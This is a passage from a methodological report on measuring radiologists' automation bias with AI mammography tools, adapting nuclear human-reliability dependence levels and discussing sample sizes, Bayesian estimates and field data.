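With ten readers and a *ρ* of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and 140 readings are worth about 38 independent ones.

The 0.3 is an assumption, but other data suggest it is not too pessimistic. Povyakalo and colleagues plot the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers in the British trial, defined as the share of the 50 unaided readers who missed it. All 50 readers found 18 of the cancers, while most readers missed some of the others. The average difficulty was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.32), and this spread implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.45. The correlation may be lower among cancers that an AI missed, because fewer of them are easy.

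Some published intervals don't account for this problem. Povyakalo and colleagues give a sensitivity of 0.898 for the less skilled readers on easy cancers, with an interval of 0.884 to 0.911. That interval assumes that 1,977 readings of 45 cancers are independent. Even with a *ρ* of 0.1, it should be about 2.3 times as wide.

Adding readers does little to reduce this uncertainty. Doubling the readers from 10 to 20 raises the effective sample size from 38 to 42, while doubling the cases from 14 to 28 raises it to 76. With 14 cases and a *ρ* of 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 47, however many readers are added.

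Readings by the same person are also correlated, because readers differ in skill and in how much they trust the AI. This adds (cases per reader − 1) times the within-reader correlation to the factor. If that correlation is 0.1, the factor rises from 3.7 to 5.0 and the effective sample size falls to 28.

### Intervals for the running example

The table applies these corrections to *C* = 0.61 and *k* = 0.29. It treats the published medians as pooled error rates and uses normal approximations, which are rough for samples this small.

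| Assumptions | Effective readings per condition | 95% interval for *d* | Nearest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings independent, *k* known exactly | 140 | 0.34 to 0.56 | High |
| *ρ* = 0.3 within cases, *k* known exactly | 38 | 0.23 to 0.67 | Moderate or high |
| As above, plus a correlation of 0.1 within readers | 28 | 0.20 to 0.71 | Moderate or high |
| *ρ* = 0.3 within cases, *k* estimated, pairing ignored | 38 | 0.14 to 0.65 | Moderate or high |
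| As above, with pairing | 38 | 0.22 to 0.61 | Moderate or high |

The interval falls within a single level only under the unrealistic assumptions in the top row. All the other intervals extend below 0.32, the cut-off between moderate and high dependence.

The fourth row accounts for uncertainty in the unaided error rate, which also comes from only 14 cancers. The last two rows use the logarithm of the ratio of the two accuracies, which suits ratios better but shifts both ends of the interval downwards. On that scale, the second row's interval would run from 0.18 to 0.63, so uncertainty about *k* moves the lower end only from 0.18 to 0.14.

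Pairing narrows the interval because the same ten people read the same 14 cancers both times. If the set happened to contain several faint tumours, accuracy would be low with and without AI, and some of that effect would cancel out of the ratio. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two overall accuracies. A stronger correlation would narrow the interval further.

To use the pairing properly, an analyst needs to know how often each reader answered the same case differently with and without the tool. Povyakalo and colleagues call a decision "aided" if the reader recalled the cancer only with the tool and "hindered" if the reader recalled it only without. *d* is then the hindered share minus the aided share, divided by unaided accuracy. If a study publishes only the two accuracies, the analyst has to guess how much pairing helps.

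None of these intervals covers bias. Reading with AI always came second in this experiment, and more cases would not correct for that.

### Using the raw data

An analyst with the individual readings doesn't have to assume a correlation. The usual approach in radiology is multireader multicase analysis, which separates the variation due to cases from the variation due to readers. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) explains it for studies in which every reader reads every case under two conditions. A reader's general skill largely cancels out when the same person reads under both conditions. But readers may differ in how much the AI affects them, and only more readers can reduce that source of uncertainty.

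Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. They calculate how many cases a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve (AUC), an accuracy score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect reading. The study would need 213 cases with five readers and 134 with eight. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

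Those numbers are for conclusions about readers and patients in general. For conclusions about only the five readers in the study, 126 cases are enough. A hospital testing its own radiologists could reasonably use this smaller number, but an analyst applying the result to another hospital could not.

The MRI study also gives a check on the assumed *ρ*. Different readers' errors on the same kind of scan had a correlation of 0.43. These were errors in the AUC, but for a simple percentage correct, the corresponding correlation is exactly *ρ*.

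Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for conclusions about readers in general. The aneurysm study had three at each level of experience, so its result for very experienced readers describes only the three neuroradiologists in that group.

For yes-or-no outcomes such as a missed cancer, researchers often use a mixed-effects logistic model, which estimates the odds of an error with a separate baseline for each reader and case. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used multireader multicase analysis for the AUC and mixed models for sensitivity and specificity. To get *d*, an analyst has to convert the model's odds ratio back into two average error rates.

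To bootstrap the eye-tracking data, an analyst would draw ten readers at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and 14 cancers from the original 14 in the same way. Each reader's two answers to a cancer would stay together. The analyst would calculate *d* for this artificial study, repeat the process thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used both a mixed model and a bootstrap. In the study, 32 clinicians judged the likely cause of patients' hoarseness from voice recordings and basic patient information. One to two weeks later, they reviewed their answers alongside an AI assessment. Of 800 pairs of answers, 99 changed from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by 7.0 percentage points.

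If those pairs were independent, the counts would give a 95% interval of 4.1 to 9.9 points. The bootstrap interval was 1.7 to 13.5 points, which is twice as wide and about what 190 independent pairs would give. Resampling readers and cases together tends to overstate uncertainty somewhat, so the true loss of information is probably smaller.

Accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong and rose by 14.7 when it was right. Together with the overall gain, these figures imply that only about 260 of the 800 pairs involved a wrong AI answer. Those pairs came from at most 55 patients, because the AI got only 55 wrong in the whole test set. The part of a study that matters for *d* can be much smaller than the whole study.

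### A sample-size calculation that counts readings

The aneurysm study shows how a sample-size calculation can miss this problem. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* defines the sample size as readers × cases × readings per reader and case. The researchers calculated that they needed 208 readings for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, and collected 360.

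By that rule, 104 radiologists who each read a single scan twice would also have been enough, although the result would provide no evidence about any other scan.

The calculation also seems to treat pairs of readings as single readings. It was for a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which here compares each reader's readings of the same scan with and without AI. For the assumed effect size, the standard formula gives 196 pairs for the equivalent *t*-test, and the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more. The 208 is therefore almost certainly a number of pairs, and 360 readings make only 180 pairs. Half of the scans had no false mark, which leaves 90 pairs for studying automation bias, or 30 for each level of experience.

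Even a sample this small can show a large effect. The inexperienced readers' correct dismissals fell from 19 to 7 out of 30. With a *ρ* of 0.3 and pairing ignored, the interval for *d* is 0.10 to 0.85. The false marks almost certainly misled these readers, but the interval includes moderate, high and complete dependence.

### No change is not zero dependence

The very experienced readers gave the right rating in 19 of 30 readings under each condition, so the estimate of *d* is zero. Even if all the readings were independent, the interval would run from −0.47 to 0.32, with the upper end just below the cut-off for high dependence. With a *ρ* of 0.3, the upper end rises to 0.39. Pairing could lower it to about 0.3.

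In the most favourable case, the same 19 readings were right both times and the false marks made none of them wrong. Even then, a 95% interval for 0 out of 19 extends to 18%, which is more than enough for moderate dependence.

The advanced residents who chose management plans provide better evidence of weak dependence. They were right in 68 of 75 readings with correct advice and 67 of 75 with wrong advice. Treating the readings as independent gives an interval for *d* of −0.10 to 0.11. This interval is narrower partly because there were more readings and partly because accuracy close to 100% varies less by chance. Its upper end still just reaches moderate dependence, and accounting for clustering would widen it.

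An analyst should therefore not enter zero dependence just because a study found "no significant difference". Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting a confidence interval, not only a test result. In their MRI example, the difference in AUC was not significant (*p* = 0.0517), but its interval ran from just below zero to 0.088, so a researcher who considers a difference of 0.08 important could not rule one out.

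### How many cases would separate the levels

The next table shows how many independent readings a study would need for an 80% chance of distinguishing zero dependence from each of three other levels. The figures are based on an unaided error rate of 0.29, a 5% significance level and no pairing. The last column converts the readings into the number of AI-wrong cases needed with ten readers and a *ρ* of 0.3.

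| Zero dependence compared with | Conditional HEP | Independent readings per condition | AI-wrong cases for ten readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.326 | 2,650 | 980 |
| Moderate | 0.391 | 340 | 125 |
| High | 0.645 | 27 | 10 |

Fourteen cancers are enough to detect high dependence but far too few to distinguish zero from low dependence. If an AI misses a fifth of cancers, finding 980 AI-wrong cases would require a collection of about 4,900 cancers. The archive of a million screening examinations is one of the few that large. A study is unlikely to have ten radiologists read 980 missed cancers twice. Pairing might halve the number of cases, but the study would still be impractical.

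Low dependence is hard to distinguish from zero dependence in image reading because the error rate is high. In a control room with a basic HEP of 0.01, about 210 independent trials per condition would be enough to detect low dependence. But confusing the two levels does less harm in image reading, because their conditional HEPs differ by less than four percentage points.

A more useful goal is to show that dependence is no worse than low. Hillis and Schartz describe noninferiority tests, which are tests of whether one condition is worse than another by less than a chosen margin. If the margin is the cut-off between low and moderate dependence, a *d* of 0.096, and the true *d* is zero, the test requires about 690 independent readings per condition. With ten readers, that means roughly 255 AI-wrong cases, which is still a large study but not an unreasonable one.

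The Singapore mammography study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, was fairly large, with 17 readers and 500 cases, half of them cancers. If an AI missed a fifth of those cancers, a study with this design would have 50 AI-wrong cases and 850 readings of them. With a *ρ* of 0.3, these are equivalent to about 147 independent readings. The study would therefore be about as precise as the eye-tracking experiment would be if its 140 readings were independent.

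### A probability for each level

When *d* is uncertain, an analyst can report a probability for each level instead of choosing one. This requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (how plausible each value of *d* was before the study) and updates it with the data.

A beta distribution is a convenient prior for an error rate. Its two parameters work like counts of errors and correct answers from earlier experience, and updating means adding the new counts to them. When both parameters are 1, the prior is flat, meaning it treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

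In the running example, 38 effective readings per condition correspond to about 23 errors with wrong advice and 11 without. With the flat prior, the conditional HEP has a beta distribution with parameters 24 and 16, and the basic HEP has one with parameters 12 and 28. Each pair of values drawn from the two distributions gives a value of *d*, and the probability of a level is the share of pairs whose *d* falls within that level's cut-offs.

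A flat prior for the two error rates makes some dependence levels more likely than others. Before any data, it gives a 51% chance to zero or negative dependence and only a 4% chance to low dependence, because only a narrow range of *d* rounds to low. The next table therefore also shows a prior that gives each level an equal chance, and a sceptical prior for an analyst who expects experts to resist bad advice. Both alternatives change the total probability of each level but keep the relative plausibility of values within it. The "zero" column includes negative dependence.

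| Prior | Probability | Zero | Low | Moderate | High | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat for both error rates | Before | 51% | 4% | 11% | 21% | 13% |
| | After | <1% | 1% | 19% | 80% | <1% |
| Equal for all levels | Before | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| | After | <1% | 4% | 30% | 66% | <1% |
| Sceptical | Before | 40% | 30% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| | After | <1% | 9% | 46% | 45% | <1% |

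All three analysts can dismiss zero and complete dependence, but their probabilities for high dependence range from 45% to 80%. An analyst who used the flat prior and wrongly treated all 140 readings per condition as independent would get 96%, so ignoring clustering can matter as much as the choice of prior.

The risk estimate varies less across the three priors than the probability of high dependence. Averaging THERP's conditional HEPs over the probabilities, with *k* = 0.29, gives 0.59 for the flat prior, 0.56 for the equal one and 0.50 for the sceptical one. A model that has to use a single level would use 0.645 for the flat and equal priors and 0.39 for the sceptical one, although the data are the same. A model that can accept an average or a full distribution should therefore use one.

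### How nuclear analysts update error rates

Human reliability analysts often have even less data than this. Yang and Park's estimate of 19.9%, for example, rests on one joint failure among five participants, and they give no interval. An exact 95% interval for one failure in five runs from 0.5% to 72%, so with their very small *k*, the result is compatible with every level from zero to high. Yang and Park then use estimates of this quality in a regression to test which features of two tasks, such as sharing an area of the display, predict the dependence between them.

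In *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, Groth, Smith and colleagues show how analysts can combine sparse data with an existing method. They set the mean of a beta prior to the HEP that SPAR-H assigns to a task, then update the prior with the successes and failures of crews in a simulator. Their data came from the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, and covered 15 runs by four crews.

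For a complex accident with barely enough time to respond, SPAR-H gave an HEP of 0.167. One of the four crews failed, which raised the estimate to 0.214. When the definition of failure also included a 40-minute limit, three of the four failed and the estimate rose to 0.50. The definition of failure therefore affected the result more than the update did, much as it did for the ratings and follow-up decisions in the aneurysm study.

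For an easier task, the prior HEP was 0.001, and four successes lowered it only to 0.00099. The prior is equivalent to half a failure in 500 earlier attempts, so four more attempts barely change the estimate. Groth and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data hardly shift this kind of prior when errors are rare.

For errors as common as those in image reading, the same kind of prior has very little effect on the estimate. THERP's high level at *k* = 0.29 gives a conditional HEP of 0.645. Used as a prior by the method of Groth and colleagues, this counts as only 1.4 earlier readings. Adding 23 errors in 38 effective readings gives an estimate of 0.61. Starting from the moderate level, at 0.39, gives 0.60. The sceptical prior in the table had more influence because it was designed to make high dependence unlikely.

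These updates estimate one average error rate. In *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data*, Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021) warn that the true error rate varies among crews, plants and scenarios, so pooling their data can make analysts overconfident. They propose a hierarchical model, which estimates the spread of error rates as well as the average.

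In a test on artificial data, the 95th percentile of the true error rates was four times the 5th. After 1,000 observations, the pooled model gave a range whose upper value was only 1.5 times the lower one. The hierarchical model gave a range whose upper value was about 13 times the lower one, which is too wide but doesn't hide the variation. With more data, the hierarchical model's range narrowed towards the true one, while the pooled model's range kept shrinking around the average.

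A hospital that takes *d* from a reader study faces the same problem, because its own radiologists may be easier or harder to mislead than the average reader. In the artificial data, differences between crews were hard to separate from chance because each crew did a task only once. Reader studies can show such differences more clearly when each reader judges several cases, as in the eye-tracking experiment, where each reader judged 14 missed cancers.

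Greco and colleagues also consider an analyst who later adds results from ten crews at one plant. The hierarchical model's estimate moves further towards the local results than the pooled model's does, because its wider prior allows for the plant being unusual. A hospital that plans to test its own radiologists on a few AI-wrong cases should therefore start from the spread among readers in the published study, not the narrower interval around their average.

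## From test sets to routine use

A hospital's patients and radiologists differ from those in a reader study. If fewer of the patients' cancers are hard to see than in the study, the conditional HEP changes even when the same radiologists use the same tool in the same way.

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) built a model that separates this effect from changes in behaviour. They wanted to use results from the British CAD trial, which included a high share of cancers, to predict what would happen in ordinary screening.

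### Adding up over classes of cases

An analyst who uses the model first sorts the cancers into classes of similar difficulty. Each class makes up a share *p* of all cancers, and the tool misses a cancer in that class with probability *m*. Readers have two miss rates in each class: *s* when the tool has marked the cancer and *C* when it has not. Their overall miss rate is a sum over the classes:

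miss rate = Σ *p*[(1 − *m*)*s* + *mC*]

Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with two classes, using invented numbers whose sizes they consider realistic. The last column and the other values of *C* and *d* below are new calculations.

| Cancers | Share in trial | Share in field | Tool misses (*m*) | Readers miss, tool right (*s*) | Readers miss, tool wrong (*C*) | *d*, with *s* as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
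| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 0.05 |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% | 0.83 |

Out of 1,000 cancers in the trial, the tool misses 56 easy ones and 82 difficult ones. Readers also miss 10 of the 56 and 74 of the 82, so *C* over all cases is 84/138, or 0.61. Out of 1,000 cancers in the field, the tool misses 63 easy ones and 41 difficult ones, and readers also miss 11 and 37 of these. *C* is now 48/104, or 0.46, although nobody has changed their behaviour. An analyst who applied the trial's 0.61 to the field would predict that the tool and readers both miss 63 cancers per 1,000, instead of 48.

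Pooling the two classes gives a *d* of 0.52 in the trial and 0.36 in the field. Both round to high dependence, but dependence is low for the easy cancers and complete for the difficult ones. It is safer to keep the classes separate and reweight them by the hospital's own mix of cases. This requires an estimate of what share of the hospital's cancers are difficult, and the cancers within each class must be nearly alike for both the tool and the readers.

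Averages alone are not enough either. If *t* is the gap between a class's two miss rates, *C* − *s*, the equation becomes

miss rate = average *s* + (average *m* × average *t*) + covariance of *m* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the tool fails most often in the classes with the largest gap. In the field example, the three terms are 0.166, 0.009 and 0.014, and they sum to 0.189. Leaving out the covariance would lower the expected number of missed cancers from 189 to 175 per 1,000.

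A software update can change *C* in the same way as a new mix of patients. Strigini and colleagues consider making the tool ten times less likely to miss a cancer in either the easy or the difficult class. If the tool improves on the easy class, the readers' overall miss rate in the field falls only from 18.9% to 18.7%, but *C* rises from 0.46 to 0.80 because almost all the cancers the tool still misses are difficult. If it improves on the difficult class, the miss rate falls to 17.1% and *C* to 0.22. A rise in *C* after an update therefore does not prove that radiologists have become more dependent on the tool.

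### A large gap without any influence

Readers miss 90% of difficult cancers when the tool fails and 40% when it succeeds, which makes it look as if the tool strongly influences them. Strigini and colleagues warn that such a gap can also appear when a class mixes easier and harder cases, because the tool and the readers both tend to fail on the harder ones.

Their numbers can arise this way. Suppose that 54% of the "difficult" cancers are almost invisible. The tool misses 71% of these and 6% of the rest. Readers miss 95% of the almost invisible cancers and 20% of the rest, whatever the tool shows. Overall, readers miss 90% of the cancers the tool misses and 40% of those it catches, as in the table. The *d* of 0.83 would then come entirely from shared difficulty.

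Sorting cancers into finer categories reduces this problem, but an analyst can never be sure the categories are fine enough. Unaided readings of the same cancers are a better check.

### How radiologists may behave differently in a clinic

Reweighting assumes that radiologists treat each class of case as they did in the test. The first of several reasons to doubt this is that cancer is rare in screening. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, cite evidence that radiologists read differently when the share of diseased cases changes, but don't give the size of the effect. If rarity makes radiologists more reluctant to recall patients, they will miss more cancers with or without AI, which raises *k*.

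Rarity may also raise *d* if radiologists can infer from the AI's score how rare cancer is. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain that they showed radiologists the AI's risk scores partly to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should recall fewer healthy women if they know that cancer is rare among those with low scores, and miss fewer cancers if they know that it is common among those with high scores. But when the AI gives a low score to a woman with cancer, the same bias would make radiologists more likely to miss it.

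Apart from false alarms, the AI's errors are also much rarer in use. In the two planted-error experiments on mammograms, 30% of cases had wrong suggestions. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 cancers that the AI left unmarked among 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, or about one in 800. In Norway, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that only 1.8% of screen-detected cancers were among the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores. But false alarms were common at Johns Hopkins, where the tool gave 38% of healthy mammograms an intermediate or elevated score.

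A radiologist therefore has good reason to be reassured by a low score. At Johns Hopkins, healthy mammograms were about seven times as likely to get a low score as those with cancer. In the 2004 case set with 20 missed cancers, healthy cases were only twice as likely to have no marks as cases with cancer. A radiologist who weighed this evidence correctly would defer to the tool more in the clinic than in that experiment, so the experiment might understate *d*.

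The British trial suggests the opposite. It used the same tool as the 2004 experiment, but the tool failed on a smaller share of cases. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) counted the decisions that differed with and without the tool. For the cancers that the tool missed, 89 readings were right without it and wrong with it, and 73 were the reverse, a net loss of 16 correct readings.

Unaided readers had been right in about 320 to 520 readings of those cancers, depending on which published count of missed cancers is correct. That makes *d* 0.03 to 0.05, or low dependence, compared with 0.32 in the 2004 experiment. Even if the readings were independent, a true *d* of about 0.13 could have gone undetected by chance. The kind of failure probably explains part of the difference, because few of the trial's cancers had no marks at all, and cancers without marks had the largest *d* in 2004. A test set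 will give a higher *d* than a clinic if it contains a larger share of the most misleading failures.

Training before an experiment can also increase trust. Readers in two of the experiments first saw five or ten correct outputs in a row, which may raise *d* above its value in a clinic that has just installed a tool, where radiologists may still be sceptical. None of the ten Johns Hopkins radiologists had used an AI mammography tool before their hospital introduced one. But radiologists can develop the same trust more slowly in a clinic, and published advice may add to it. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes researchers who concluded that radiologists "can likely trust low-risk AI results" in an annual screening programme.

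In an experiment, no patient suffers if the reader is wrong. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) lists accountability among the factors studied as possible influences on automation bias. In routine use, fear of missing a real cancer could make radiologists check the AI more carefully, which would lower *d*. But recalls also have consequences, and a clinic can handle only so many, so radiologists may demand stronger signs of cancer before they recall a patient whose image has no mark. Alberdi and colleagues call this a raised diagnostic threshold, and it would increase *d*.

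Time pressure probably raises miss rates. Alberdi and colleagues describe a mechanism in which checking false marks leaves the reader less time and attention for searching the rest of the image. The reader can then miss a cancer, even one the tool has marked correctly, without trusting the tool at all.

Reading times from Germany are consistent with radiologists searching images less thoroughly when the AI has cleared them. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in the PRAIM project. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those for which it gave no opinion. The tag itself may account for only part of this 14-second difference, because images tagged "normal" are presumably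 easier to read and the researchers could not measure reading times without AI.

Radiologists learn how a tool behaves over months of use. The ethnographers who observed British readers saw them form beliefs about what the tool would and would not mark, which the 2005 paper calls a "biography" of the tool. Strigini and colleagues expected that this learning could make readers either more complacent or better at spotting the tool's failures.

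Complacency seems the greater risk, because radiologists usually learn within weeks when the AI has correctly drawn their attention to a cancer, but may never learn of one that they and the AI both missed. In MASAI, the increase in cancer detection with AI was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity, and perhaps growing trust reinforced by such feedback, could explain the rise. Greater trust would help patients when the AI was right, but it would also raise *d* for the cancers it missed.

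Radiologists in a clinic also have information that most experiments leave out, such as earlier mammograms and, in many countries, a second reader's opinion. Either could expose an AI error and lower *d*. Since some of these influences raise *d* and others lower it, and nobody has measured most of them, an analyst cannot correct a laboratory value of *d* by a standard amount.

### A count from Johns Hopkins

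Nobody appears to have published a field estimate of *C*. The main obstacle is that a cancer missed by both the AI and the radiologist looks like a correct negative result. Nobody orders a biopsy, and the hospital records no error unless someone finds the cancer later.

The first Johns Hopkins results show how misleading the early records can be. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that the AI missed 15 of 171 diagnosed cancers. The 171 cancers amount to 7.0 per 1,000 women, which is the study's detection rate, so the radiologists had found all of them. Calculating *C* from these data would give 0 out of 15, as if radiologists caught everything the AI missed.

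Ambinder and colleagues later followed an overlapping group of patients for a median of 17 months. They mainly studied how the AI performed after breast surgery or a biopsy, but rearranging their counts shows how radiologists responded to its errors.

| AI output for the cancer | Cancers | Missed by the radiologist | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 175 | 3 | 2% |
| Marked only other places | 13 | 7 | 54% |
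| Low risk score | 17 | 8 | 47% |

Radiologists missed 15 of the 30 cancers that the AI had left unmarked, so *C* is 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.69. The raw-difference shortcut gives a *d* of 0.48, or high dependence. That value of *d* includes shared difficulty, because nobody read the same cancers without AI. If radiologists would have missed half of them anyway, the AI's influence was zero.

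The count may still omit some missed cancers. Nine of the 18 that the radiologists missed were found only because the women were at high risk and had additional MRI scans. Eight were lumps that someone could feel, and one appeared by chance on a chest scan. Other women may have had cancers that an MRI scan would have revealed, and counting those cancers would raise *C*.

Some of the missed cancers, though, were probably invisible on the mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and, even in hindsight, could find no sign of cancer on the original images for 19 of them (41%). In the Swiss study *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) classed 82 of 119 interval cancers (69%) as having no visible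 abnormality.

If the same shares of the 15 double misses at Johns Hopkins were invisible, removing the invisible ones would lower *C* to between 0.24 and 0.37. The true shares may be higher because the AI missed these cancers too. The AI's miss rate would need the same correction, as with the 2004 case set.

The hospital could estimate the missing baseline from its own archive. Its first study compared the AI period with 21,630 mammograms from 2022 and 2023, before radiologists had the tool. The hospital could run the AI on those images now, then use the old reports and later diagnoses to find which cancers the AI misses and how many of those the radiologists missed without it.

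### Estimating *d* when the missed cancers are unknown

Measuring *d* may not require the count of double misses needed for *C*, because the conversion formula uses only the ratio of two accuracies. If two groups of AI-cleared examinations contain the same share of cancers, the ratio of their detection rates is enough, because the unknown share cancels out.

The German study has the necessary counts because the AI ran on every examination but displayed its output in only one of the available viewers. Among "normal" examinations, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 when at least one of the two readers used that viewer, and 25 in 107,164 when neither did. These rates, 0.13 and 0.23 cancers per 1,000 examinations, give a *d* of 0.45, but with so few cancers the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.69.

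The groups may also have contained different shares of cancers. Radiologists chose a viewer for each examination, sometimes after seeing the AI's tag in the list of cases. Eisemann and colleagues report that some used the AI viewer for examinations tagged "normal" and the ordinary one for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function for much of the study. If radiologists also switched to the ordinary viewer when a "normal" image looked suspicious, they moved cancers into the comparison group and made *d* look larger. The researchers adjusted their main results for the choice of viewer, but not these counts.

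The recall rates are another reason for doubt. If the tag had reassured radiologists, they should have recalled fewer of the women it covered, but they recalled slightly more, 12.3 per 1,000 with the AI viewer compared with 10.8 without it. The estimate of *d* could also be too low, because in 59% of the AI group only one of the two readers used the AI viewer. Altogether, the German data are compatible with anything from no influence to high dependence.

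Randomisation would prevent radiologists from sorting the cases. MASAI was randomised, but the control group's images did not go through the AI during the trial. In Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, lead researcher Kristina Lång says her team is now running the AI on those images and checking which interval cancers were visible in hindsight. With those results, MASAI would amount to a trial in which chance decided whether radiologists saw the AI's output.

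*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. AI support did not make screening worse overall. But these figures combine all cancers, so a large gain on those the AI flagged could hide a loss on those it scored as low risk.

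Even among low-scoring women, a lower detection rate with AI could come from losing the second reader, because one radiologist read these examinations in the AI group and two read them in the control group. Comparing the single reader in the AI group with only the first reader in the control group would largely solve this if the trial recorded each reader's decision separately.

A screening programme could run such a comparison itself by hiding the AI's output on a random share of examinations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.45, it would need radiologists to find about 62 AI-missed cancers among the examinations with hidden output. At the Johns Hopkins rate of unmarked cancers, that would take roughly 110,000 mammograms in total, about the size of MASAI. The German "normal" tag covers far fewer cancers, so testing it would take more than 900,000.

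If the AI helps patients overall, hiding its output deprives some of them of that help. A programme could instead record each radiologist's decision just before the output appears, so that every case is still read with the AI. This first decision would supply *k*, but only for readers who commit to an answer before seeing the output. The AI would also have to stay completely hidden until then, which it did not in MASAI, where the marks were off at first but the risk score was already on the screen.

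### Planting known cancers in the daily workload

Pesapane advises radiologists to write a line every time they overrule the AI or it overrules them, so that after a year they can see where the tool fails in their own department. Such a log would be useful for false alarms and for cancers that only one of the two caught. It would not include cancers that both missed, because the radiologist and the AI agreed on those cases.

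Seeded cases would fill that gap. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) suggest occasionally adding fictitious cases with wrong tool output to radiologists' normal work, to remind them of the errors the tool can make. A hospital could also use these cases to measure *C*, since it would know in advance that each one contained a cancer. If it hid the AI's output on half of them, it could measure *k* as well.

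Seeding has to be rare to keep the work realistic. One seeded cancer per 800 examinations would roughly double the number of AI-missed cancers that a radiologist at Johns Hopkins encounters. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year, as most of the MASAI radiologists did, would see about six seeded cancers. Ten such radiologists would produce about 60 readings of seeded cancers a year, 30 with the AI's output and 30 without it. If every seeded case were different and the readers were alike, those readings would be just enough to distinguish high dependence from zero at an unaided error rate of 0.29.

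The seeded images would need believable earlier mammograms and patient records, and someone would have to block any recall letters to the fictional patients. Radiologists who know about the scheme may also search cleared images more carefully. That would be good for patients, but the measured *C* would then apply only while the seeding continued.

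## Choosing between zero, intermediate and complete dependence

Few hospitals have measured dependence themselves, with seeded cases or otherwise, so most analysts will have to take a dependence level from published studies or from the rules of an existing method. Nuclear analysts wrote those rules for people who work one after another. Applying them to AI advice takes some interpretation, and the conversions to image reading below are new.

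### How current methods choose a level

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) sets out the NRC's procedure for pairs of human failures. The guidance was open for public comment until 26 January 2026, according to the NRC's *Research Information Letter Report* (2025).

In Step 1, the analyst sorts each pair of failures into one of three groups. Two failures are completely dependent if both tasks use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and nobody has a chance to recover from the fault before the second. Otherwise, the analyst checks whether the tasks share a function or system, a time, people, a location or a procedure. The failures are independent if the tasks share none of these, and need further analysis if they share any.

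An AI and a radiologist who look for cancer in the same image share at least a function, so they are not independent, but they are usually not completely dependent either. Complete dependence is right for cancers that do not show on the mammogram. Such a mammogram is the closest equivalent of a faulty procedure, because the AI and the radiologist both rely on it, it explains the AI's miss, and they may have no other evidence of the cancer. The other cancers go on to further analysis.

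In Step 2, the analyst lists the ways in which the first failure could make the second more likely, discards those that do not apply, and gives each of the others a low, medium or high impact value, *P*. The conditional HEP is then

*C* = 1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)…

This equation has the same form as THERP's, with the product of the (1 − *P*) terms in place of 1 − *d*. An analyst who has measured a *d* of 0.45 could therefore enter 0.45 as a single impact value. An analyst who doesn't have enough information to choose a value selects "high".

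Kichline and colleagues also warn analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure. Shared difficulty is one such condition, so Step 2 should exclude it. The *k* in this equation should therefore be the miss rate on cancers the AI misses (0.29 in the running example) rather than the rate on all cancers (0.15).

Users of THERP have to justify assuming independence, whereas Whaley and Kelly advise users of SPAR-H, a simpler method that borrows THERP's levels, to assume independence unless they have a compelling reason not to. THERP describes work at the scale of pressing a button, while SPAR-H describes whole groups of tasks, and checking one image is closer to THERP's scale. Even under SPAR-H, a low AI score for a woman with cancer is a compelling reason not to assume independence, because it is misleading feedback.

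The SPAR-H table assigns a dependence level based on whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time and in the same place, and whether new cues appear between them. Whaley and Kelly let analysts choose another level if they can justify it, so analysts could use a measured *d*.

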